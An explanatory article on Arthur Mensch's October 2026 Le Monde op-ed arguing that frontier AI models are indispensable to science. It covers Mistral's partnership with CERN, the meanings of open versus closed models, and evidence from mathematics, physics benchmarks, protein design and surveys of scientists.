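# Arthur Mensch's October 2026 Le Monde op-ed on frontier models and open science

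## The op-ed, its author and the CERN announcement

On 15 October 2026 the French newspaper Le Monde published an op-ed by Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris artificial intelligence company Mistral. Mensch argued that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, are "now indispensable to scientific progress", and he criticised companies that keep their advances closed. The same day, Mistral and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that they intend to develop AI models for science together, starting with physics.

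Mensch's article was a *tribune*, the French term for an op-ed, which is a signed opinion piece by someone outside the newsroom. Le Monde gives its own view in separate editorials, so the claim about science is Mensch's and not the newspaper's. He has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company sells AI models and competes with the firms that keep theirs closed.

Mensch's two points are logically separate. The first, that science now depends on frontier models, is a factual claim that can be checked against evidence. The second, that companies are wrong to keep their advances closed, is a judgement about conduct. Someone could agree that researchers need these models and still think a company right to hold back a dangerous one, or doubt the need and still want the models open.

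### Mensch and Mistral

Mensch, who is 34, studied at École Polytechnique, an engineering school outside Paris. From 2015 to 2018 he wrote a doctoral thesis at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, on statistical methods for very large collections of brain scans. After a postdoctoral position in Paris, he joined the Paris office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in late 2020. There he worked on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. He left in 2023 to found Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta.

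In January 2026 Mensch spoke to students at École Polytechnique, his old school. According to the school's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), he told them that Mistral wants to push the boundaries of all areas of science through AI. He also warned that models for materials science or quantum physics will require data, simulators and a great deal of human thought, and that AI has only a minor role to play in a whole range of sciences. That last remark is hard to reconcile with the word "indispensable" in his op-ed nine months later. The two are consistent only if "scientific progress" means progress across science as a whole, with AI hardly affecting some disciplines.

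Mistral develops language models and sells access to them. It also offers paid versions of its chatbot, Vibe (called Le Chat until May 2026), and systems that it adapts for companies and governments. It employs more than 1,000 people. *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA* (Soufi, 2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion on 8 September 2026, and investors now value the company at €21 billion. Openness is a selling point for Mistral as well as a principle, and the company presents itself as a maker of models that customers can download and run themselves, so that businesses and public institutions can "own, customise and control their AI".

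In May 2026 Mistral announced that it was buying Emmi AI, a company from Linz in Austria that builds models to speed up industrial simulation. Engineers normally work out how air flows around a car by having a computer solve the equations of fluid motion, which is slow. Emmi's models learn from such simulations and then estimate the answer for a new shape far faster. Emmi AI (2026) announced that its co-founders and a team of more than 30 researchers and engineers would join Mistral. Mistral's *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026) lists aerospace, cars, semiconductors and energy as target industries. Johannes Brandstetter, a co-founder of Emmi and its chief science officer, was among those who moved, and he spoke for Mistral when it announced its work with CERN.

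### What CERN and Mistral signed

CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider, the machine in which physicists smash protons together. According to its 15 October release, CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral to establish a long-term strategic partnership. A statement of intent is ordinarily not a contract; it records what the parties mean to do and leaves money, ownership and deadlines to later agreements. According to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026), the two sides disclosed neither a timeline nor a budget.

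The planned Large Physics Model is a single model that would learn from billions of simulated proton collisions and do tasks for which physicists now use a chain of specialised algorithms.

CERN's release quotes only two people, Enrica Porcari and Brandstetter, and not Mensch. Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, says the laboratory wants to advance AI capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". Brandstetter, now Mistral's vice-president of AI for engineering, talks about exploring what large models can bring to particle physics and about their potential to lead to discoveries. He is much more tentative than Mensch, his chief executive, was in Le Monde the same day. The release does not mention the op-ed or commit CERN to Mensch's argument.

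Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for subatomic physics, published *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* a day later. The article says the announcement was made at an AI summit in Dublin that week, and compares the Large Physics Model with the language models behind ChatGPT. It says the model would learn from measurements, analyses, publications and theory, and would help to answer questions about physics. CERN's release describes a different model, which would learn from simulated collisions and process detector signals. CERN's description is the safer one to follow because CERN is a party to the agreement and Nikhef is not.

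Mensch's op-ed is about general-purpose models, but the project his company announced the same day is specialised.

### Frontier models and foundation models

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further to modify it.

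A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is an example from November 2026. A model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. The term does not indicate whether the public can download the model.

"Foundation model" describes how developers make and use a model: they train it once on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Researchers disagree about exactly what qualifies. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a review of the field, adopts a deliberately generous definition with three conditions:

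1. The developers have pretrained the model on a large amount of data, with the explicit aim of giving it a rich internal representation of that data on which other tasks can build.
2. They then use this representation to adapt the model to another task, or to the same task on different data.
3. The adapted model does better than the same model would have done without the representation.

Anyone with the model can test the third condition by training two copies of the same network on the new task, one starting from the pretrained weights and the other from random weights. If the pretrained copy does no better, the model does not meet the condition.

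Frontier large language models are foundation models that cover many subjects, while other foundation models mostly keep to one field. Researchers at a US supercomputing centre and their collaborators built one of these, OmniLearned, for particle physics. It began as a tool for studying jets, the narrow cones of particles that form when quarks and gluons from a collision combine. Berkeley Lab reports that it is state of the art in particle physics and shows promise in other sciences. It is not considered a frontier model because it cannot write letters or computer programs.

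CERN's October announcement describes the Large Physics Model as the first foundation model for collider physics, but OmniLearned already exists, and so does a review article about such models. The claim is easier to defend if "first" refers to scope. CERN wants one model to learn across the whole path from detector signal to identified particle, while OmniLearned focuses on jets, which are only one part of what a collision produces.

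### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A second set of terms describes what a model's owner lets other people have.

| Kind of model | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Use through the owner's service, or no use at all | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight | The weights, to download; the training data and methods may stay private | Mistral Large 4 |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code, under a licence that allows reuse | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle) |

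*Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. Mistral had opened a preview of the model on 6 October, so when Mensch's op-ed appeared on 15 October, people could try his company's largest model but could not yet download it.

Many people blur the distinction between these rows by calling anything downloadable "open source". École Polytechnique's write-up of Mensch's January talk mentions Mistral's commitment to "open source models", whereas Mistral describes itself in CERN's release with the narrower term "open-weight". Software is open source when programmers can read and change the code that people wrote. Weights are the output of training. They are closer to a finished program than to its source, and nobody can determine by reading them which data was used.

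In autumn 2026, the most capable publicly available models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were all closed. Baba Aissa (2026), in *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie*, writes that Mozilla, in a report of 14 September, put open models 4.4 months behind the best closed ones.

### Four meanings of "open"

Open science is the practice of making results, data, methods and tools available for others to check and build on. It is much older than AI, and scientists who practise it usually think of papers, datasets and software. For AI models, "open" can mean four different things, and a company can offer some without the others.

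*Open results.* A laboratory publishes what it found with the help of a model, such as a mathematical proof or the design of a new protein. Other scientists can often check the finding without the model, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what produced it, and a chemist can make the protein and test it. But they may be unable to repeat the search that led to the finding or use the model on their own problems.

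*Open access* means that anyone may use the model, free or for a fee, while it stays on the owner's computers. (Publishers use the phrase differently, for journal articles that are free to read.) Researchers can ask the model their own questions, but the owner still decides which ones it will answer, what they cost and when to retire a version of the model.

Anyone may download a model with open weights. A research group can keep the exact version it used for a paper, run it on confidential medical records without sending them to an outside company, and retrain it for a narrow specialty. But at one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fill about a terabyte of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. Licences can also restrict what people do with a downloaded model, and Mistral's licences differ from model to model.

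With *open methods*, the developer publishes the training data, the code and the procedure. If a model correctly answers a hard chemistry question, it may have worked the answer out, or the answer may have been in its training data. Someone who can search that data is far better placed to tell which. Other groups can also rebuild the model from scratch with one thing changed, if they can pay for the computing.

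If a company sells access to its model to anyone who pays and publishes the discoveries it makes with the model, its results and access are open, but its weights and methods are closed. Whether it "keeps its advances closed" depends on which of these the critic means. Porcari's word "shared" is ambiguous in the same way. CERN could share physics results that the Large Physics Model helps to produce, an online service for physicists, the model's weights, or the training code together with the simulated collisions. Its release of 15 October does not rule out any of these.

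## What Mensch argued and how it was received

Mensch's two points do not by themselves reveal which companies he named or what he asked of governments, laboratories and firms. But they fit together as a simple argument:

1. Science now needs frontier models.
2. Companies that keep their advances closed hold science back.
3. Frontier models, or the advances behind them, should therefore be open.

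Only the claim about need is in Mensch's own words. He criticised companies for being closed, but the reason given here, that they hold science back, is inferred from the rest. The conclusion is also inferred, since someone can object to a company's secrecy without thinking that it must release its models. Mensch may have defended these steps in the full article, or made a different argument.

Even if science needs these models, it does not follow that they should be open. Laboratories also need electricity, and they buy it. The conclusion requires assuming that paying for access to a closed model is not enough, that openness does more good than harm, and that someone will pay to develop frontier models that anyone can then download.

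### What "indispensable" could mean

Mensch may have used the word to mean that some results are now out of reach without a frontier model, or would take so long that nobody would attempt them. On that reading, a company that shares its model with nobody also decides who can make certain discoveries. He can hardly have meant literally that scientific progress would stop without frontier models, because science advanced without them until a few years ago.

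He may instead have been thinking of competition. If most groups in a field use frontier models, a group without them will publish later and win fewer grants, even if the field as a whole could have managed without the models. In that case, the models are indispensable to individual scientists, and the complaint about closed models is about fairness between laboratories or countries. Mensch has made that kind of argument about Europe. According to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he warned of "leftovers" if the continent gives up on frontier models.

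The weakest possibility is that the models only save time. Boursorama's *Le Cern s'associe à Mistral pour développer une IA* (2026) says the system CERN and Mistral want to build could help researchers work more precisely and efficiently. Plenty of software does that without being indispensable. If this is all that frontier models do for science, closing them makes research slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent any of it.

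The word "frontier" makes the claim less precise, because the frontier moves. A chemist may need a model that can plan a synthesis reliably. Once an open model can do that, she no longer needs a frontier model, even if closed models are far ahead by then. But a mathematician racing a rival to a proof may need the best model available that week.

The difference affects how much harm closure does. If open models reach each level of ability 4.4 months after closed ones, the gap Mozilla estimated in September 2026, and the chemist cannot use closed models at all, she starts her project 4.4 months late. She does not lose another 4.4 months on the next project, because open models keep improving at the same pace as closed ones. Her loss grows only if the gap widens. The gap can also be much larger than average in particular sciences, and a few months can decide who gets credit for a discovery even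 when they hardly change what is eventually known.

According to *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude* (Rakt, 2026), Mensch said a week before the op-ed that Mistral was only a few months behind the American companies and would soon be able to produce the same mathematical results as OpenAI. This is in tension with the charge that closed companies hold science back. If Mistral can match those results within months and then publish its weights, the closed companies have delayed other researchers by only those months.

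His best answer would be that the gap stays short only because some developers still publish. Companies that are behind learn from other people's papers and released models, and would take longer to catch up without them. The harm would then come from many companies closing their work, with each company's decision adding only a little.

### What it means to hold science back

A company that trains a powerful model and sells access to it leaves scientists better off than if it had never trained the model. It holds science back only in comparison with a world where it also released the model. Mensch's criticism relies on that comparison, which is fair only if the company would still have built the model knowing that it would have to give it away.

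Withholding a model's weights also hurts different people than withholding its training methods. A biologist who wants to use a frontier model gains a good deal from the weights, if her institute has the computers to run them, but very little from a paper on training methods, because she could not afford to train such a model. A rival developer gains most from the paper. If Mensch was asking companies to publish their methods, Mistral would be among the main beneficiaries, and scientists would benefit mostly through the better models that Mistral and others could then build.

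Mistral has complained before that companies are becoming less open. In its account of its founding, it dates the trend to 2022 and states its mission as making frontier AI "open to all", a phrase that could equally mean cheap access or published weights.

Gizmodo reports that the top American laboratories still mostly keep their best systems closed, while China's strongest laboratories have leaned heavily towards releasing weights. The op-ed's description therefore fits the leading American companies better than the Chinese ones. Four months earlier, Mensch had attacked two of the American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a dispute about regulation. That makes them plausible targets of the op-ed but does not show that he named them. The description also fits some of Mistral's own actions. According to Fortune (2025), critics accused the company of abandoning its open-source ethos after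 it released several closed models and offered them through Microsoft's cloud service.

### Whether access is enough

Much of science already relies on equipment that scientists cannot fully inspect. Manufacturers of DNA sequencers and electron microscopes keep parts of their designs and software secret. Researchers test the machines on samples of known composition and publish their findings. If a closed model is an instrument of this kind, scientists need a good supplier and a way to test the model, but not its weights.

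But a microscope stays in the laboratory after the sale, and its manufacturer cannot replace it overnight with a slightly different one, as the owner of a closed model can. In this respect, a purchased microscope is more like an open-weight model. The comparison supports Mensch on open weights but not a demand for open training methods, because nobody expects a microscope to come with instructions for manufacturing it.

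Access might also fall short because of confidentiality. In a LinkedIn post covered in The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*, Mensch warned businesses that companies selling closed models store more and more of their customers' data and can see how those customers work. He claimed that some AI laboratories have used such information to target their most successful customers. A similar worry applies to research. A group that describes an unpublished idea to a closed model sends it to a firm that may be doing its own research. A contract can forbid the firm to use what it receives, but the group would find it hard to check compliance.

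Another concern is whose interests shape the tool. *Science, common goods and digital sovereignty*, a 2026 article in the journal *Infonomy*, describes a structural asymmetry in research, where scientists increasingly draw knowledge together using systems that commercial companies own and run according to their own incentives. The article proposes an AI governed by a community. This goes further than releasing weights, because by the time anyone downloads a model, its developer has already chosen the training data and decided what counts as a good answer. Retraining can change some of this, but a company's open-weight model only partly addresses the concern about commercial control.

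Supporters of closed models can reply that most of these problems have narrower remedies. A company could promise researchers to keep each version running for ten years, delete their data, charge universities less and let independent scientists test the model in depth. If such promises were binding and companies kept them, many scientists would have what they need without anyone releasing weights. They still could not retrain the model freely or take it apart to study how it works. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for research that requires changing or inspecting a model than for research that only requires asking it questions.

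The argument is strong in a different way when a company gives outsiders no access at all, because nobody can then say that the existing service is adequate for scientists. But the company could fix this by selling access, and the case for going further and releasing open weights would still need the same additional reasons as before.

### What openness costs

Even if access is not enough, publishing a model's weights could still do more harm than good. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who abuse the service. Once it has published the weights, it cannot take back the copies, and anyone with the skill can try to train the refusals away. Whether these risks outweigh the benefits depends on the model, and companies' reasons for keeping theirs closed deserve more attention than Mensch has tended to give them.

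In June 2026 Mensch dismissed at least some of those reasons as self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation of the AI industry, and according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he replied that they simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up. The article's headline credits him with the phrase "marketing of fear". He may be right about the motive, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true, so the profit does not show that the risk is small. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out that Mensch's own argument for openness leads to products that Mistral sells, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it.

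A deeper problem is that Mensch's claims of great need and low risk can conflict. The more a model can do for science, the more it can do for someone with bad intentions. A model that vaccine designers cannot do without may also be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In such a field, evidence that scientists need the model also suggests that acting on Mensch's conclusion would be riskier.

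This does not happen with every model. A model that identifies particles in a collider is of little use to a criminal, so CERN could release one with much less risk. But Mensch's claim concerns general-purpose models, and one that is good at particle physics is usually good at many other things. A developer cannot release only the weights behind the model's harmless abilities. It can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the more it excludes, the less useful the model becomes to scientists who work on the same subjects for good reasons.

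The argument may therefore succeed for some models and fail for others. The conclusion that frontier models should be open is sweeping, and a defender of the op-ed could argue more modestly that companies should release a model unless they can show a specific danger in doing so. This would still change a good deal, because companies would have to justify keeping a model secret.

### Who would pay

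Keeping a finished model closed seems wasteful in one respect, because copying its weights costs almost nothing and each additional scientist who downloads them adds to the benefit. But the company also has to pay for the next model. If anyone can run its best model for free, it has to find that money elsewhere, and if it can't, there may not be a next model.

Patent law deals with a similar problem by giving inventors an exclusive right to their invention for a limited time, usually 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. A company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets can keep them indefinitely without publishing them. A delayed release would bring some of the same balance to AI models, because the developer would sell access for a while and then publish the weights. How useful this was to science would depend on the delay, since a model released after three weeks may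 still be near the frontier and one released after two years almost certainly would not be.

A company could also give away some models and charge for others. Mensch told Fortune that Mistral remained fully committed to open source while generating revenue. This approach may well sustain a company, but it doesn't show that anyone will fund open models at the frontier. If a company's best models earn its money by being closed, its open models will tend to be second best.

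Large users could also pay for a model together. The Next Web reports that Cosine, a British startup, has brought in the telecoms company BT, the bank HSBC and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems to build a British frontier model. That shows some willingness to share the cost. But these companies want a model under national control, and firms that have paid for one may see no reason to let competitors download it.

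Governments have less need to earn the money back, and they have paid for scientific equipment on this scale before. CERN's member states, for example, jointly finance machines that no university could afford. Governments could fund an open frontier model in the same way, but they would have to keep paying, because a frontier model may be overtaken within months, while a collider remains useful for decades. If governments are the only realistic source of money, Mensch's closing demand falls mainly on them, and criticising companies for being closed achieves little.

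### Responses in the press and among physicists

Coverage of Mistral's deal with CERN does not show whether scientists, politicians or the companies Mensch criticised responded to his op-ed, or whether he replied to them. Reuters reported the deal on the day the op-ed appeared but did not mention the article. The Swiss ICTjournal's *Le CERN et Mistral veulent créer un modèle d’IA* (2026), published a day later, mentions neither the op-ed nor Mensch.

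One physicist, Sascha Caron of Nikhef and Radboud University, spoke about the same broad subject that week, in a keynote at the AI summit in Dublin on 16 October. He argued that Europe must invest quickly and heavily in its own AI infrastructure to stay at the forefront of science, and that it urgently needs to build a first Large Physics Model of its own. Caron coordinates physics for SCIANCE, a European network that promotes AI in research. Nikhef's report of the speech does not connect it with the op-ed. The institute is about to introduce Mistral's system for its own use.

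Caron's position only partly overlaps with Mensch's. Caron wants Europe to have its own capacity, so a European model that only European laboratories could use might satisfy him, though not anyone who thinks that science needs open models. He also singled out a model for physics, whereas Mensch's claim was about general-purpose ones. A physicist could agree with everything in Caron's speech and still doubt that frontier models are indispensable to physics.

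## Whether science now depends on frontier models

Mensch's word "indispensable", applied to frontier models, can mean that science cannot progress without them, that scientists cannot keep pace without them, or only that they are very useful. The best evidence for the first meaning would be a result that capable people had tried for years to get without such a model and failed.

Showing that science depends on frontier models requires comparing them with substitutes. If an older, downloadable or specialised model can do the same job, science may depend on AI without depending on frontier models.

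### Mathematics

Mensch's claim is strongest in mathematics, where an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the largest possible number of pairs is smaller than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The model's proof shows that for some fixed exponent above 1, this limit fails for arbitrarily large values of n. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The research group Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath*, cites the result as a significant contribution that AI made autonomously.

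The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume at each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule reverses the first. By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample, which makes the conjecture false for lists of three or more numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. To check it, one computes the determinant and then looks for two different lists that the rule turns into the same list, which no rule can reverse.

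Mathematicians failed to settle either of these questions in about eighty years without a frontier model. That is good evidence for "no progress without them", at least for these two results, but it isn't conclusive, because somebody might have solved either one without one the following year.

Two cases could be exceptions, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) covers the whole field. Djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance rather than from a machine working alone. Counterexamples, which can look like lucky finds, make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results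 of the past decade.

On 6 October 2026, nine days before Mensch's op-ed, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says they came from an unreleased internal model, and that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Of the results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, and each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model made headway on about one problem in eleven, so a mathematician interested in a particular problem can't count on an answer. But at that price, a group with the model can attempt hundreds of problems, which a group without it can't match.

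It also seems to matter which model a mathematician has. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' first responses to the release. One of them, Xiaolei Wu, had tried many times with ChatGPT to settle a well-known question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F. OpenAI's internal model settled it, and Wu guessed that he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough computing power. This is one person's guess about his own failure, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support Mensch's claim, because Wu already had AI and apparently lacked only frontier-level AI.

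A case from a month later looks more like a race. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with internal Claude models and written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and other people soon confirmed that it was correct. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) recounts that the president of the American Mathematical Society published a "Hurried Announcement" about Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had nearly reached a similar result on his own. Masullo's proof still had substantial gaps. If he can fill them, frontier models were not necessary for this result, though Alpöge still reached it first with their help.

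Some mathematicians object that solved problems are a poor measure of progress in their subject. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, wrote that the end goal must always be human understanding and that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. The mathematician David Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the real innovation in his most inventive preprint was the language that made its theorem possible, especially two of the definitions. Other people later built on that language. On this view, 372 papers delivered at once by a machine are material for progress, which comes when people absorb them. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list, expects that checking and digesting the proofs will take months.

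The objection weakens the evidence from the count of 32 but doesn't eliminate it. Mathematicians can't study the ideas in a proof until somebody has found it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method than the standard one for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, but the improvement is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in all sorts of new ways, some of them practical.

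### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work largely by deduction, and the best models can now do many of their calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Contributors often started from a calculation in one of their own recent papers and changed it enough to change the answer. One problem builds on a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them. This took one of the original authors about a day.

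The team gave each problem, without hints, to five AI agents. An agent is a model with software that lets it write and run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web. Each agent had one attempt at each problem in each version, and most problems had an eight-hour time limit. The team marked only the final answers, which they had converted to numbers so that a computer could compare them.

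| Model | Weights | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | Open | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Several looked wrong at first, but the experts rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors in them, and concluded that Astra had been right. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. None of the other models solved that problem either.

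Chandra and colleagues conclude that some frontier models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But a typical problem in the set would take a world expert about a day or less, so the model saves that expert at most about a day, which is very useful but not essential. It matters more to a physicist from a neighbouring specialty, who would need much longer and might not attempt the problem at all.

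The best open-weight model in the table solved little more than half as many problems as Astra, which seems to show that physicists need a frontier model. Some of that gap probably reflects size and price, since developers usually give the name "Flash" to smaller, cheaper models, and Google's closed Flash model also finished well behind the leaders. The agents also worked without the help that physicists normally give. Chandra and colleagues believe that even the weakest agents would do substantially better if a researcher looked at their output and asked for corrections. With that help, an open-weight model may be good enough, though it would save the physicist less time.

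No agent working alone has yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something computable. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team has not measured either tendency.

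Two other benchmark papers suggest a similar division. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-mark models' answers and found the leading physics benchmarks close to saturation, the point at which models get nearly every answer right and the test can no longer distinguish the better ones. *PHYRD* (2026) includes 43 problems that require analysis under altered theoretical conditions. The remaining failures involve the structure of the theory and missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

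Physics also has a limit that mathematics doesn't, because two theories can both be free of contradictions and only an experiment can show which one describes the world. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even if he had found one, someone would still have had to test it.

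### Protein design

In laboratory science, a model's usefulness depends mainly on how often its proposals work in experiments. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published experimental tests of this kind in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Biologists usually use specialised models to design new proteins, and the company wanted to know whether a general-purpose model could do it by reasoning and writing code.

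To design a protein that sticks to a chosen target, a designer chooses a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, finds a chain of amino acids that will fold into that shape, and discards candidates that look unlikely to work. A laboratory then makes the remaining candidates and measures whether they bind. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 only chose the shapes. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates. OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 candidates against five targets. Thirty-five (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target.

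The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model whose weights anyone can download, reported a success rate of 19%. A biologist who wanted a new binding protein could therefore get one without a frontier model, though the two figures come from separate experiments and don't prove that RFdiffusion is better. In OpenAI's own experiment, the frontier model needed specialised models to finish the job.

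GPT-6.2 did more of the work in the second experiment. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their targets. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the task was easier because the model started from proteins that already bound their targets.

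Frontier models may soon overtake the specialised ones here. On a computer test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026), another Chinese report, states that GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how a small molecule fits into a protein about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L, a specialised model. If laboratory tests bear out such scores, biologists will have good reason to prefer a general-purpose model. In November 2026 the evidence showed only that frontier models were "very useful", and for designing new binding proteins it did not clearly show an advantage over the tools biologists already had.

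### Daily use and the testing bottleneck

Famous proofs and new proteins are weak evidence of how much AI helps with everyday research. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. If a 40-hour week's work now takes 33 hours and the rest goes back into research, a scientist gets about a fifth more done. That is a large gain from one tool, but in many fields a colleague without it could still keep up by working longer or hiring an assistant. The time savings are also self-reported, and Google has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells AI.

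Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that scientists spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output. The survey also can't distinguish frontier models from cheaper or older ones, so it is weak evidence for a claim about frontier models. The scientists surveyed used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues drew on this survey, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and concluded that general-purpose and specialised models complement each other. Scientists use general-purpose models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised ones for predictions in their own field. AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein structure contributed to a Nobel Prize, is a specialised model.

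OpenAI's researchers found a similar pattern among the company's own users. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, tasks that may not require the newest model. Nearly all respondents to an accompanying survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the question was hypothetical and measured expectations, not whether discovery had already sped up.

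In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, about 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. A backlog grows when a laboratory comes up with ideas faster than it can test them. Suppose a group used to think of four hypotheses a month and test all four. With AI it thinks of eight, but it tests only five because cells still take days to grow and the microscope is still booked. The group does more science than before, but its backlog grows by three hypotheses a month.

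The same limit applies to a single project. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five for reading, coding, analysis and writing, and five for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes five and a half months. Even an infinitely fast model would only cut that to five, so a better model alone could at most double the project's speed. After the tenfold speedup, the group gains more from another technician or a robot than from a better model. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, draws a similar contrast from the Google study in Scientific American. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

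A longer list of hypotheses can still help if a model is good at ranking them, because a laboratory can then test the most promising first. Google DeepMind describes a case from 2024. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Before they published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top.

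The story is impressive, but it is better evidence that frontier models are useful to science than that science depends on them. Penadés's team got the answer without AI, and could recognise the right hypothesis because they had already done the work. Starting with that hypothesis would have saved them years, though they would still have had to test it. A result from 2024 also doesn't show that a microbiologist needs a 2026 frontier model. If open models are only months behind, as Mozilla estimated, today's should be much better than whatever model Google was using then.

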